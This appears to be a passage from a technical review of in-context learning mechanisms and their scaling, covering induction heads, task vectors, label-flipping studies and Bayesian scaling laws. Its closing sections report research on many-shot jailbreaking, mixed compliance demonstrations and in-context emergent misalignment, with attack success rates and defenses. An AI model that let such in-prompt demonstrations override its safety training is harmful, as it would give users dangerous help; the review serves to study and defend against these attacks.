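Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, provide stronger causal evidence from a harder task. They trained a four-layer transformer on equations such as "ab = c", where each letter stands for an element of a group, a set whose elements combine by fixed rules. The letters' meanings change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work out the rules from the equations in the prompt. Its accuracy was nearly perfect even when neither the final equation nor its reversed form had appeared before, and it could handle groups not in the training data.

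One method the model learned was copying. Patching one head restored 91 percentage points of probability when the same equation had appeared earlier, and no other head restored more than 8. The same head could use "ba = c" to answer "ab =". The model also learned to recognize the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, and to rule out answers that earlier equations made impossible. It was much weaker at chaining several equations, with about 60% accuracy. In earlier studies that gave each token a fixed meaning, models learned geometric representations of numbers instead. The comparison suggests that a small model develops symbolic methods when memorizing token meanings doesn't help.

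### Recalling a stored task or inferring a new one

A model can use examples to identify a task it already knows or to work out a new one. The two-layer transformer in *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) only had to do the first. It learned three tasks, each of which labeled the same items differently, and had to identify the current task from four examples. The query's item never appeared in these examples, so the model could not copy the answer from them.

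The model learned this in three stages. At first it ignored the examples and answered from memory, which gave 30–40% accuracy. It then attended to the labels but not to the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally, its first layer combined each item with its label, its second layer attended to these pairs, and accuracy rose to 100%.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied when a model recalls a task and when it infers one. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The model could memorize the tables and identify which one applied, or estimate a new table from the sequence in its context.

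To recall a table, the model averages a representation λ of each pair of neighboring states into a task vector φ, and then combines this vector with the current state to predict the next one:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here ψ stands for the later layers and $\hat\pi_n$ for the predicted probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the task vector from one chain into a sequence from another, the model made predictions for the first chain. The averaging resembles how examples combine almost linearly into a function vector in Gemma 2 2B.

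To infer a new table, the model instead uses an induction head that averages over whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Which method it learns depends on the number of chains in training:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, it memorizes them.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, it first learns to infer new chains but switches to memorization if training continues.
- Above about 7,000, an estimate that Gibson and colleagues obtained by extrapolation, it should keep inferring.

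The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the model the chain's identity, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the model can store and retrieve.

A task vector can encode a new task rather than point to a memorized one. In a simplified network that could not form an induction head, the task vector supported accurate predictions for new chains, provided it had about 100 dimensions, enough for every entry in the table, and the training data were diverse. Task vectors in small transformers tend to be noisy, so *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* adds a term to the training loss that rewards the model for solving the task from the vector alone.

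Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that one model can use both methods. They trained small transformers to predict rolls of biased dice, Markov chains and linear functions. On familiar tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the task vectors:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

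Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position t, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task k, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current token. The weight $\alpha_{t,k}$ is close to the probability that the sequence comes from task k, given the tokens so far. As evidence accumulates, the hidden state moves towards a single task vector.

For new tasks, the models used a different, nearly orthogonal part of the hidden state. Yan and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context was lost. A loss above 100% means the predictions were worse than those made without context.

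| Training data | Without the task-vector part: familiar / new tasks | Without the other part: familiar / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |

The researchers chose the second part by searching for directions that mattered for rare training tasks, so it is unsurprising that removing it somewhat hurt performance on new tasks. But removing it hardly affected the familiar tasks, and removing the same number of random directions had little effect on new ones.

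As in the study by Gibson and colleagues, training on more tasks moved the models from recall to inference. Yan and colleagues attribute this shift to the amount of data per task. When they kept that amount constant as they added tasks, they saw no shift over the range they could test. Making the model up to 16 times wider only delayed the shift. Gibson and colleagues instead propose that a capacity limit explains their upper threshold. Both explanations could hold, since a model may first run short of data for each task and only later run out of room to store the tasks.

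Yan and colleagues also examined word tasks such as antonyms in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Prompts for ordinary tasks moved the hidden state towards the matching task vector, while prompts for unnatural variants left it nearly orthogonal to the space of known tasks. This may be why a few heads can trigger antonyms but not a classification with invented labels. The evidence from the pretrained models is only observational.

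### Why ordinary text may not be enough

Nearly all of these networks were trained on sequences that they could predict well only by inferring a rule or task from the context, so small models trained on ordinary text may not develop the same mechanisms. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) tested a two-layer transformer on data designed to resemble encyclopedia entries. Each sequence described one subject, and the wording before each fact indicated its type, such as a country or a date.

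The model learned the facts but got almost nothing right on prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where only the examples show that the answer should be a country. The researchers then trained it further on prompts that required this inference for half of the subjects. It learned to answer for the other half too, and compact task vectors formed in its hidden states. This also worked when the extra training prompts, unlike the test prompts, kept a few words of description between each subject and its fact.

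Real text is more varied than these entries and includes lists, tables and glossaries, in which earlier items show what kind of item comes next. Şahin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models that formed FV heads without any synthetic tasks. But GPT-2 Small, which was trained on web text, had no significant symbol abstraction heads.

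## How far the mechanisms explain gains in in-context learning with model size

Large models store more knowledge from training than small ones, so they usually do better with or without examples. To test whether they also learn more from the examples, researchers change the labels so that prior knowledge no longer gives the answer. Larger models often still do better on these tests, and an explanation of this advantage has to identify what small models lack.

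### Flipped and arbitrary labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five families of models on seven classification tasks, usually with 16 examples per class. In one experiment they flipped the examples' labels, so that positive movie reviews were labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%.

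When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the lowest score among Google's PaLM models was 31%. Small models mostly stayed above 50% because they kept answering from prior knowledge. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so Wei and colleagues classed every GPT-3 model as "small". This makes their conclusion that the ability to follow flipped labels emerges with size partly circular.

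The PaLM models provide a cleaner comparison because they had the same training data and differed only in size. A second experiment replaced the meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar". In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, but the model with 540 billion scored well above it.

Later results with flipped labels are less clear. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with correct ones, so the models did not simply ignore the examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot override a label's meaning. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but this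 rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it would be zero for any model.

The accuracy figures are more informative. With eight flipped examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 47.4% on movie reviews, down from 92.5% with correct labels, so about half its answers followed the flipped labels. GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, had similar results with more examples, although the prompts and mix of tasks differed.

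### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divided in-context learning into two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and then relying on prior knowledge. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

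- Correct labels, which allow both abilities.
- Random labels from the usual set, such as "positive" and "negative". The pairing carries no information, so this setting is meant to isolate recognition.
- Numbers, letters or symbols in place of the labels, with no description of the task. This setting is meant to isolate learning.

The models were GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every size. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten percentage points. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with size, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with correct labels. The rise was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

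Recognition may still improve with model size despite the flat line for random labels. If larger models rely more on how inputs and labels are paired, random pairs will hurt their performance more, which could hide the improvement. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might solve the abstract version by mapping "0" and "1" back to a familiar task, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

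Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Their adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a model with more than twice the parameters. A larger model might therefore gain partly by reducing this competition, without acquiring a new mechanism.

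### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for these two abilities in individual attention heads. Each possible label y has a vector $u_y$, which the model uses to compute that label's logit. If a is a head's output at the end of the prompt and P projects onto the space spanned by the label vectors, the two scores are

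$$R = \lVert P a\rVert, \qquad L = \frac{1}{R}\,\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*} - u_y)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label. R is high for heads that write strongly in the direction of the labels in general, and L is high for heads that favor the correct label over the others. Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct. A head with output (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head with output (1, 0, 2) scores 1 on both.

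Removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered this share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30% because the model more often answered with a valid label that was wrong.

Token induction heads were much more similar to recognition heads than to learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Recognition heads were also largely the same across tasks, while learning heads varied.

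The name "learning head" may be misleading, because these heads attend mostly to the query and, with ordinary labels, could favor the right answer from prior knowledge alone. A further test makes it less likely that prior knowledge explains their whole effect. When Yang, Cho and Inoue replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy, while removing the recognition heads had little effect.

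If learning improves with model size, stronger learning heads would be a natural explanation. The study covers models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, but they come from three families that differ in many ways besides size. Testing the explanation would require comparing the heads across model sizes within one family.

### From copying to composition

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that reuses a nearby example from one that works out the rule. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the two strategies give different answers. Each prompt defines four word endings, such as "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to produce the fourth, "big many wug".

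The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um". Token induction also favors "wug-or-um", because "-um" followed "-or" earlier in the prompt. The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't answer from stored facts.

The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 models. The "copied share" below is the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. The last column shows how often the correct answer ranked first among all four combinations. Guessing would give 25%.

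| Family | Parameters | Copied share | Correct answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M / 1.4B / 2.8B / 6.9B / 12B | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 3% / 5% / 12% / 3% / 7% |
| OLMo-2 | 1B / 7B / 13B | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.16 | 11% / 69% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B / 1.5B / 3B / 7B | 0.86 / 0.49 / 0.10 / 0.02 | 1% / 17% / 83% / 95% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B / 8B | 0.50 / 0.09 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 34% / 86% / 99% / 100% |
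| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.09 | 84% |

Yang, Guo and colleagues conclude that size does not determine which models copy, since Pythia 12B copies and Qwen3 1.7B composes. This is true across model families, but within OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, larger models do far better.

To see which part of the prompt controls the answer, the researchers blocked attention from the answer position to one part at a time. They measured the change in

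$$m = \log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{copied})$$

In the Pythia models tested, blocking the closest example's ending ("-um") had a larger effect than blocking the requested value ("many"). The reverse was true in the models that composed new combinations. The requested value still affected the Pythia models' output. When the researchers patched in the hidden state of a different requested value, these models wrote the matching form on 59–69% of prompts if that combination was already in the prompt, but on no more than 8% if they had to construct it. Qwen3 8B constructed it 91% of the time.

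#### When copying gives way

Snapshots of OLMo-2 7B show the abilities arriving one by one over most of its training:

| Behavior | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right first ending when asked for it alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Gives the right second ending when asked for it alone | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested value than on the closest ending | 336–630 billion |
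| Ranks the correct new combination first more often than chance | 1.5–1.8 trillion |
| Writes the new combination without being given options | 3.6 trillion |

These dates depend on the thresholds, which range from 15% for writing the new combination to 85% for repeating the word. The preferred answer had changed from the copied one to the correct one by the 630-billion-token snapshot, long before the model could reliably write the correct answer.

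Seven of the 17 training runs ended above chance. In each of the seven, the requested value first became the stronger influence no later than the snapshot where accuracy rose above chance, although one run kept switching back and forth. The long delay between this change and the rise in accuracy may be specific to word endings. When codes replaced the endings in OLMo-2 7B, the two came at about the same time.

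OLMo-2 13B began to prefer the correct answer after about 2.5 trillion training tokens, four times as many as the 7B model needed. OLMo-2 1B never did so in its main training run.

#### How much the selected heads explain

For each answer, Yang, Guo and colleagues selected the five heads that pushed most strongly towards it. Silencing the five for the correct answer lowered m by 0.4 to 1.2 nats. Blocking the requested value lowered it by 4.3 to 10.5 nats in the Qwen3 models. The researchers chose heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, then swapped the sets. No model's five heads accounted for half of the blocking effect in both tests.

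Reducing copying didn't give the models the ability to write new combinations either. In two Pythia models, the researchers replaced the outputs of 16 strong induction heads with outputs from other prompts. The models copied less, but they wrote the correct new combination on only 7% and 11% of prompts, up from 3% and 5%.

### What an explanation needs

A mechanism can explain why larger models learn better from examples in the prompt only if it gets stronger with model size, removing it eliminates the larger model's advantage, and adding it to a small model produces the same ability.

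The second condition is stricter than showing that a large model needs the mechanism. Write $A_L$ and $A_S$ for the accuracies of the large and small models, and $A_L^-$ and $A_S^-$ for their accuracies after the removal. The share of the gap that the mechanism accounts for is

$$1 - \frac{A_L^- - A_S^-}{A_L - A_S}$$

Suppose the models score 80% and 50%. If removing the heads lowers the scores to 55% and 45%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, so the heads account for two thirds of it. If the scores fall to 55% and 25%, both models rely on the heads, but the heads explain none of the gap because each model loses 25 points. The third condition is necessary because destroying any essential part of the network would reduce both models to guessing, which would also close the gap.

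#### Whether the mechanisms strengthen with size

Individual heads don't consistently get stronger as models get larger. Function vector (FV) scores show no clear trend with model size, and the strongest symbolic heads have smaller effects in the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Aoyama and colleagues found that the point in training when induction heads form doesn't depend on model size.

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, July 2026) compared eight small models, correlating each model's highest induction score with how much it gained from context on a synthetic copying task. The correlation was positive but not significant (ρ = 0.57, p = 0.139). Induction should matter most for copying, so the result gives little support to the idea that induction strength explains how much models gain from context. It is also weak evidence against that idea, because there were only eight models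 and their scores were all between 0.87 and 0.98.

Combined effects fit the first condition better. The summed effect of Gao and Gao's class-matching heads nearly tripled between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. In the composition task, blocking the requested value lowered m by 4.3 nats in Qwen3 0.6B, 7.0 in the 1.7B model, 9.2 in the 4B model and 10.5 in the 8B model. The drop did not grow in the Pythia models, where it was 1.9 nats at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.6 at 12 billion. These drops measure how much a model relies on a word in the prompt, so they don't identify the heads responsible.

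#### Whether removing them removes the advantage

FV heads are the best candidates for explaining why in-context learning improves with model size, since removing them hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does, and the difference grows with size. But a larger model usually has more accuracy to lose, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between a large and a small model remains after the heads are removed.

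Token induction heads meet this condition less well. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Average accuracy on 19 in-context tasks fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% of its original value, respectively, so dependence on these heads did not grow steadily with model size. The figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model raised accuracy by 17%.

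In a stricter version of their training experiment, Şahin and colleagues also ignored the loss on tokens that the model could predict by copying a similar token, which removed 52.5% of all tokens. When the examples never contained the query's answer, this model did significantly better than the ordinary one on 16 tasks and significantly worse on ten. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore doesn't need strong copying for this kind of learning, but the experiment doesn't measure what larger models gain.

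#### Whether restoring them helps a small model

Sabry and Belz tried to strengthen induction by mixing repeated strings of random tokens into the training text. In the two smaller models, this produced slightly more induction heads and made them appear in earlier layers, but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained without these strings had more induction heads than the best altered model and did best on the 19 tasks. The added strings replaced ordinary text and made the models worse at predicting it, which could have hidden a small benefit.

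*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tested a more direct transplant, copying an induction circuit from a model with some earlier language training into a randomly initialized one. After 30 million words of further training, the transplant gave about 80% of the reduction in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, that came from starting with the whole donor model. The benefit fades quickly because the model would soon have learned the same thing without the circuit. Starting from the whole donor cut perplexity by 45% after 10 million words but by only 1% after 300 million.

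Transplanting a function vector from a large model into a small one is harder, because the two models' residual streams usually have different widths. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by using output scores, which have the same format in Qwen2.5 72B and 7B. They use the larger model's scores after ten examples to correct the smaller model's scores on prompts without examples. This transfers the results of the larger model's in-context learning, but not the mechanism that produced them.

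The clearest success came from changing the training text. Yang, Guo and colleagues continued training a partly trained 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1 billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text with documents that define word endings and then ask about them. The model then wrote the correct new combination on 99.4% of prompts, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of ordinary training. Models with 360 million parameters reached 65–84%. When the researchers instead trained a 360-million-parameter model not to attend to the copied ending through the ten heads that most favored copying, it never wrote the correct form.

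So the models' small size had not prevented them from composing. But the experiment doesn't meet the third condition for any known mechanism, because training can change every part of a model. The skill carried over to codes and to endings in Southern Quechua, which were close to what the models had practiced, but not to other tests of composition.

### Rival explanations

Larger models store more knowledge, such as capitals and translations, which helps on many of the tasks used to study function vectors. But the composition task requires no stored facts, and the larger Qwen and OLMo-2 models still do better on it. Tasks with arbitrary labels are a less decisive test of whether the gains come from more than stored knowledge, because a model that can already tell positive movie reviews from negative ones only needs to learn which symbol stands for which opinion.

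Training explains much of the difference between model families. Pythia 12B, which copies, saw only 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 7B was also still copying at that stage of its training. The amount of text isn't enough by itself, since OLMoE still copied after 5 trillion tokens, while Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to compose within 1 trillion.

The kind of training matters as well. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the accuracy of PaLM 8B with arbitrary labels by 9.6 percentage points, almost to the level of PaLM 62B. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on exercises that define a label and then use it. Compared with training on the original documents, this raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three unseen datasets. Training can thus provide some of the benefit of size, but differences in training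 can't fully explain the gains with size, because the PaLM models improved with size on identical data.

**Feed-forward layers.** The MLPs might contribute more to in-context learning in larger models. Sabry and Belz suggest this as one reason why induction heads matter little on standard benchmarks, but they don't test it. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing an MLP often hurt copying at least as much as removing the top induction head in the same layer. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. This comparison doesn't show that MLPs perform the learning, because an MLP is much larger than a single head and removing it can disrupt later layers in general.

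In every model that succeeded at the composition task, the five selected attention heads made a larger direct contribution to the correct answer than the MLPs did. This comparison leaves out indirect contributions, such as an MLP preparing information that a later head moves.

Larger models may spread the same work over more heads, as some seem to do with symbolic patterns. This would also explain why five heads account for so little of the composition effect. The five heads that favored the correct answer supplied 14% to 64% of all the heads' direct contributions to it, depending on the model.

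A mechanism may be spread over different numbers of heads in small and large models. This is compatible with the known mechanisms, because a function vector is already a sum over heads, but it makes their contribution harder to test. Removing a fixed number or percentage of heads may take out most of the mechanism in one model and only a fraction of it in another. A fairer comparison would take several models of different sizes trained on the same text, remove heads from each in order of their scores until the effect levels off, and then measure how much of the original gap in in-context learning remains.

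## Many-shot prompting and its risks as models grow

Most experiments on FV heads and symbolic heads use ten examples or fewer, but many current models can fit hundreds or thousands in a prompt. Extra examples usually help a model sort things into categories. On multi-step reasoning problems, they help some models and harm others.

### What hundreds of examples add

When a task has many possible answers, a few examples can't show them all. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a dataset with 77 categories of banking request. The model improved steadily until the prompt contained 50–70 examples of each category, roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all, and then leveled off. With only two categories, the gains end much sooner, at 16–32 examples in *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit advertising. In the same study,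 accuracy with more categories was still rising at 128 examples.

On the banking task, Llama 3.3 70B did better than the 8B model with small and moderate numbers of examples, but the 8B model caught up with more examples, and the 70B model got worse with the longest prompts. Extra examples can also hurt smaller models. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512.

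Upasani and colleagues suggest that gains level off because attention produces a weighted average. Once the examples have identified the task, further examples add little to the average and compete for attention. This explanation fits how examples combine into a function vector, but the researchers did not test it.

Reasoning tasks follow a different pattern. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked examples. Models trained to reason before answering mostly improved, while other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, became unstable and often got worse. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. It scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples when its reasoning was switched off.

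On the banking requests, examples that resembled the query worked better than dissimilar ones. They worked worse on reasoning tasks, probably because problems that look alike can need different methods. As the number of examples grew, their order mattered less for classification but more for reasoning.

A longer prompt can lower accuracy through its length alone. In one setting in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with longer ones retrieved from the training problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer of the retrieved examples, so that the total length matched the original, restored accuracy to about 68%.

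The newest results extend in-context learning to video, though with far fewer examples. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, November 2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5. One task was to change an image's colors by a rule that the prompt stated in full. Omni 1.1 could not follow the rule from the text alone, but one example reduced its error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples reduced it further in 28. On some reasoning tasks, error was lowest with one to three examples and rose with more, partly because the models mixed up elements of different examples.

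### A Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how a model's predictions change with the number of examples. They assume that the model already has several possible behaviors and gives each a prior weight. Every example then shifts weight towards the behaviors that make it likely. For one behavior against the alternatives, the odds after n examples are

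$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior weights, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of an example under the behavior and under the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from each example. The predicted probability of the next example averages P⁺ and P⁻ using the updated weights:

$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

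Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 against a behavior and each example is twice as likely under it (P⁺ = 0.8 and P⁻ = 0.4, with K = 1). Each example then doubles the odds:

| Examples | Odds for the behavior | Weight on the behavior | Probability of the next example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3.1% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97.0% | 78.8% |

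The odds rise above 1:1 after ten examples. The first five hardly change the model's predictions, so a test with only a few examples could miss a behavior that appears with a few more. Lowering the prior odds to one in a million would delay the change by only ten examples.

Real models seem to learn less from each additional example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore let the evidence grow with a power of the number of examples, N:

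$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The term b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly returns diminish. The researchers also added a steering vector of strength m, which shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, as a change in the prior would. The odds become even at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the worked example, b is −6.9 and γ is 0.69. With no steering and α = 0, N* is about 10. With α = 0.5, N* is about 99, which is why some behaviors might appear only in many-shot prompts.

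Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about five personas that language models rarely adopt by default, using up to 128 examples. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit averaged 0.98 across the five personas. Predicted and observed turning points correlated at 0.97. The predictions are of average behavior, and the researchers leave open how the models carry out the updates.

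### How well the law fits

The main alternative is a power law, in which the negative log-probability of the next example falls as $Cn^{-\alpha} + K$, where K is now just a constant. Arora and colleagues compared their law with two power laws and a logistic curve. The table gives prediction errors relative to the average probability.

| Law | Small models, whole curve | Small models, predicted from first 5% | Seven pretrained models, whole curve |
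|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The small models were trained on synthetic sequences, and the seven pretrained models have 1 to 405 billion parameters. All four laws fit the complete curves about equally well, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The Bayesian law's clearest advantage is in predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, at least in the small models. It also adds parameters with a meaning, such as the prior.

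### Whether safety training removes a behavior

Many examples of unwanted behavior in a prompt can weaken the effect of a model's safety training. Under the Bayesian law, this may be because the training only lowers the prior probability of the behavior and leaves the model able to learn it again from examples.

Arora and colleagues tested this by comparing the base Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trained version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples, the weight on those behaviors still approached its maximum. In the small models, light fine-tuning mainly changed the priors, while heavier fine-tuning also reduced the models' knowledge of the disfavored behaviors. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs affected that knowledge more.

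Training a model to resist many-shot jailbreaks can weaken the effect of adding examples, as well as lower the prior. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in this way. On three of four test sets, adding examples no longer made unwanted answers more likely, and on the fourth it raised their likelihood more slowly. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples.

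In the Bayesian law, each example then provides weaker evidence. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under the behavior, overcoming odds of 1 to 1,000 would take about 73 examples instead of ten. If each were equally likely with or without the behavior, no number would be enough. The researchers tested at most 48 examples, so they could not show that the trend stays flat in much longer prompts.

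Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured a defense that leaves the model's weights unchanged. These are the highest success rates of many-shot attacks across tests with 32 to 256 examples:

| Model | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.5% | About 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.5% | About 4% |
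| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | About 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | About 2% |

The defense had little effect on ordinary benchmarks. It is unclear exactly how success depends on the number of examples, because Chen and colleagues attribute the two highest rates to 32 examples in one place and to longer prompts in another.

Evidence on model size is limited. The larger models in the table resisted better, but the models came from different developers and had different safety training. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with small models, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Tests with flipped labels have shown that larger models can also be better at following examples that contradict their prior knowledge. Neither result shows whether a larger model with the same safety training would be easier or harder to mislead.

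### What models infer from mixed examples

A prompt can contain both benign examples, in which an assistant helps with a harmless request, and harmful examples, in which it helps with a request it should refuse. If a model inferred only that "the assistant does what users ask", both kinds should have the same effect. Dai and Patel tested this in four models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (June 2026).

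The two kinds were not interchangeable in any of the models, although the difference was small in GPT-OSS-20B, which resisted the examples best. To measure the effect of benign examples separately, Dai and Patel fitted the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(h+1) + \beta_2\log(b+1)$$

where p is the probability of answering a harmful request, h is the number of harmful examples and b is the number of benign ones. The last column shows what the fitted β₂ implies for the odds when b rises from 0 to 31.

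| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, earlier training stage | +0.092 | 1.38 |

Benign examples, most of them unrelated to safety, roughly halved the odds of a harmful answer in two models. In terms of the Bayesian law, those models may treat ordinary helpfulness as evidence that the assistant is safe. Model size doesn't explain the results, since Gemma and OLMo are about equally large.

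The last row is for OLMo after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. At that stage, benign examples made harmful answers more likely. The effect disappeared after preference training, which seems to separate general helpfulness from willingness to help with harm. Dai and Patel could compare training stages in only one model.

In three of the four models, later examples had more influence than earlier ones, which fits the tendency of FV heads to attend to recent examples. The models also differed in how they refused. Llama 3.1 8B copied a neutral opening word from the examples in 87% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never did.

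### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

Examples of one kind of bad advice can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In 2025, researchers first found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned on harmful data from a narrow domain. In 2026, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt can cause it too.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed that the effect of harmful examples depends on how a model interprets them. Each prompt contained eight pieces of harmful advice about either finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions on other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time when the advice appeared as an assistant's past answers, but less than 1% of the time when it appeared as reference material. The gap remained when they left out every question related to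 money, danger, health or crime.

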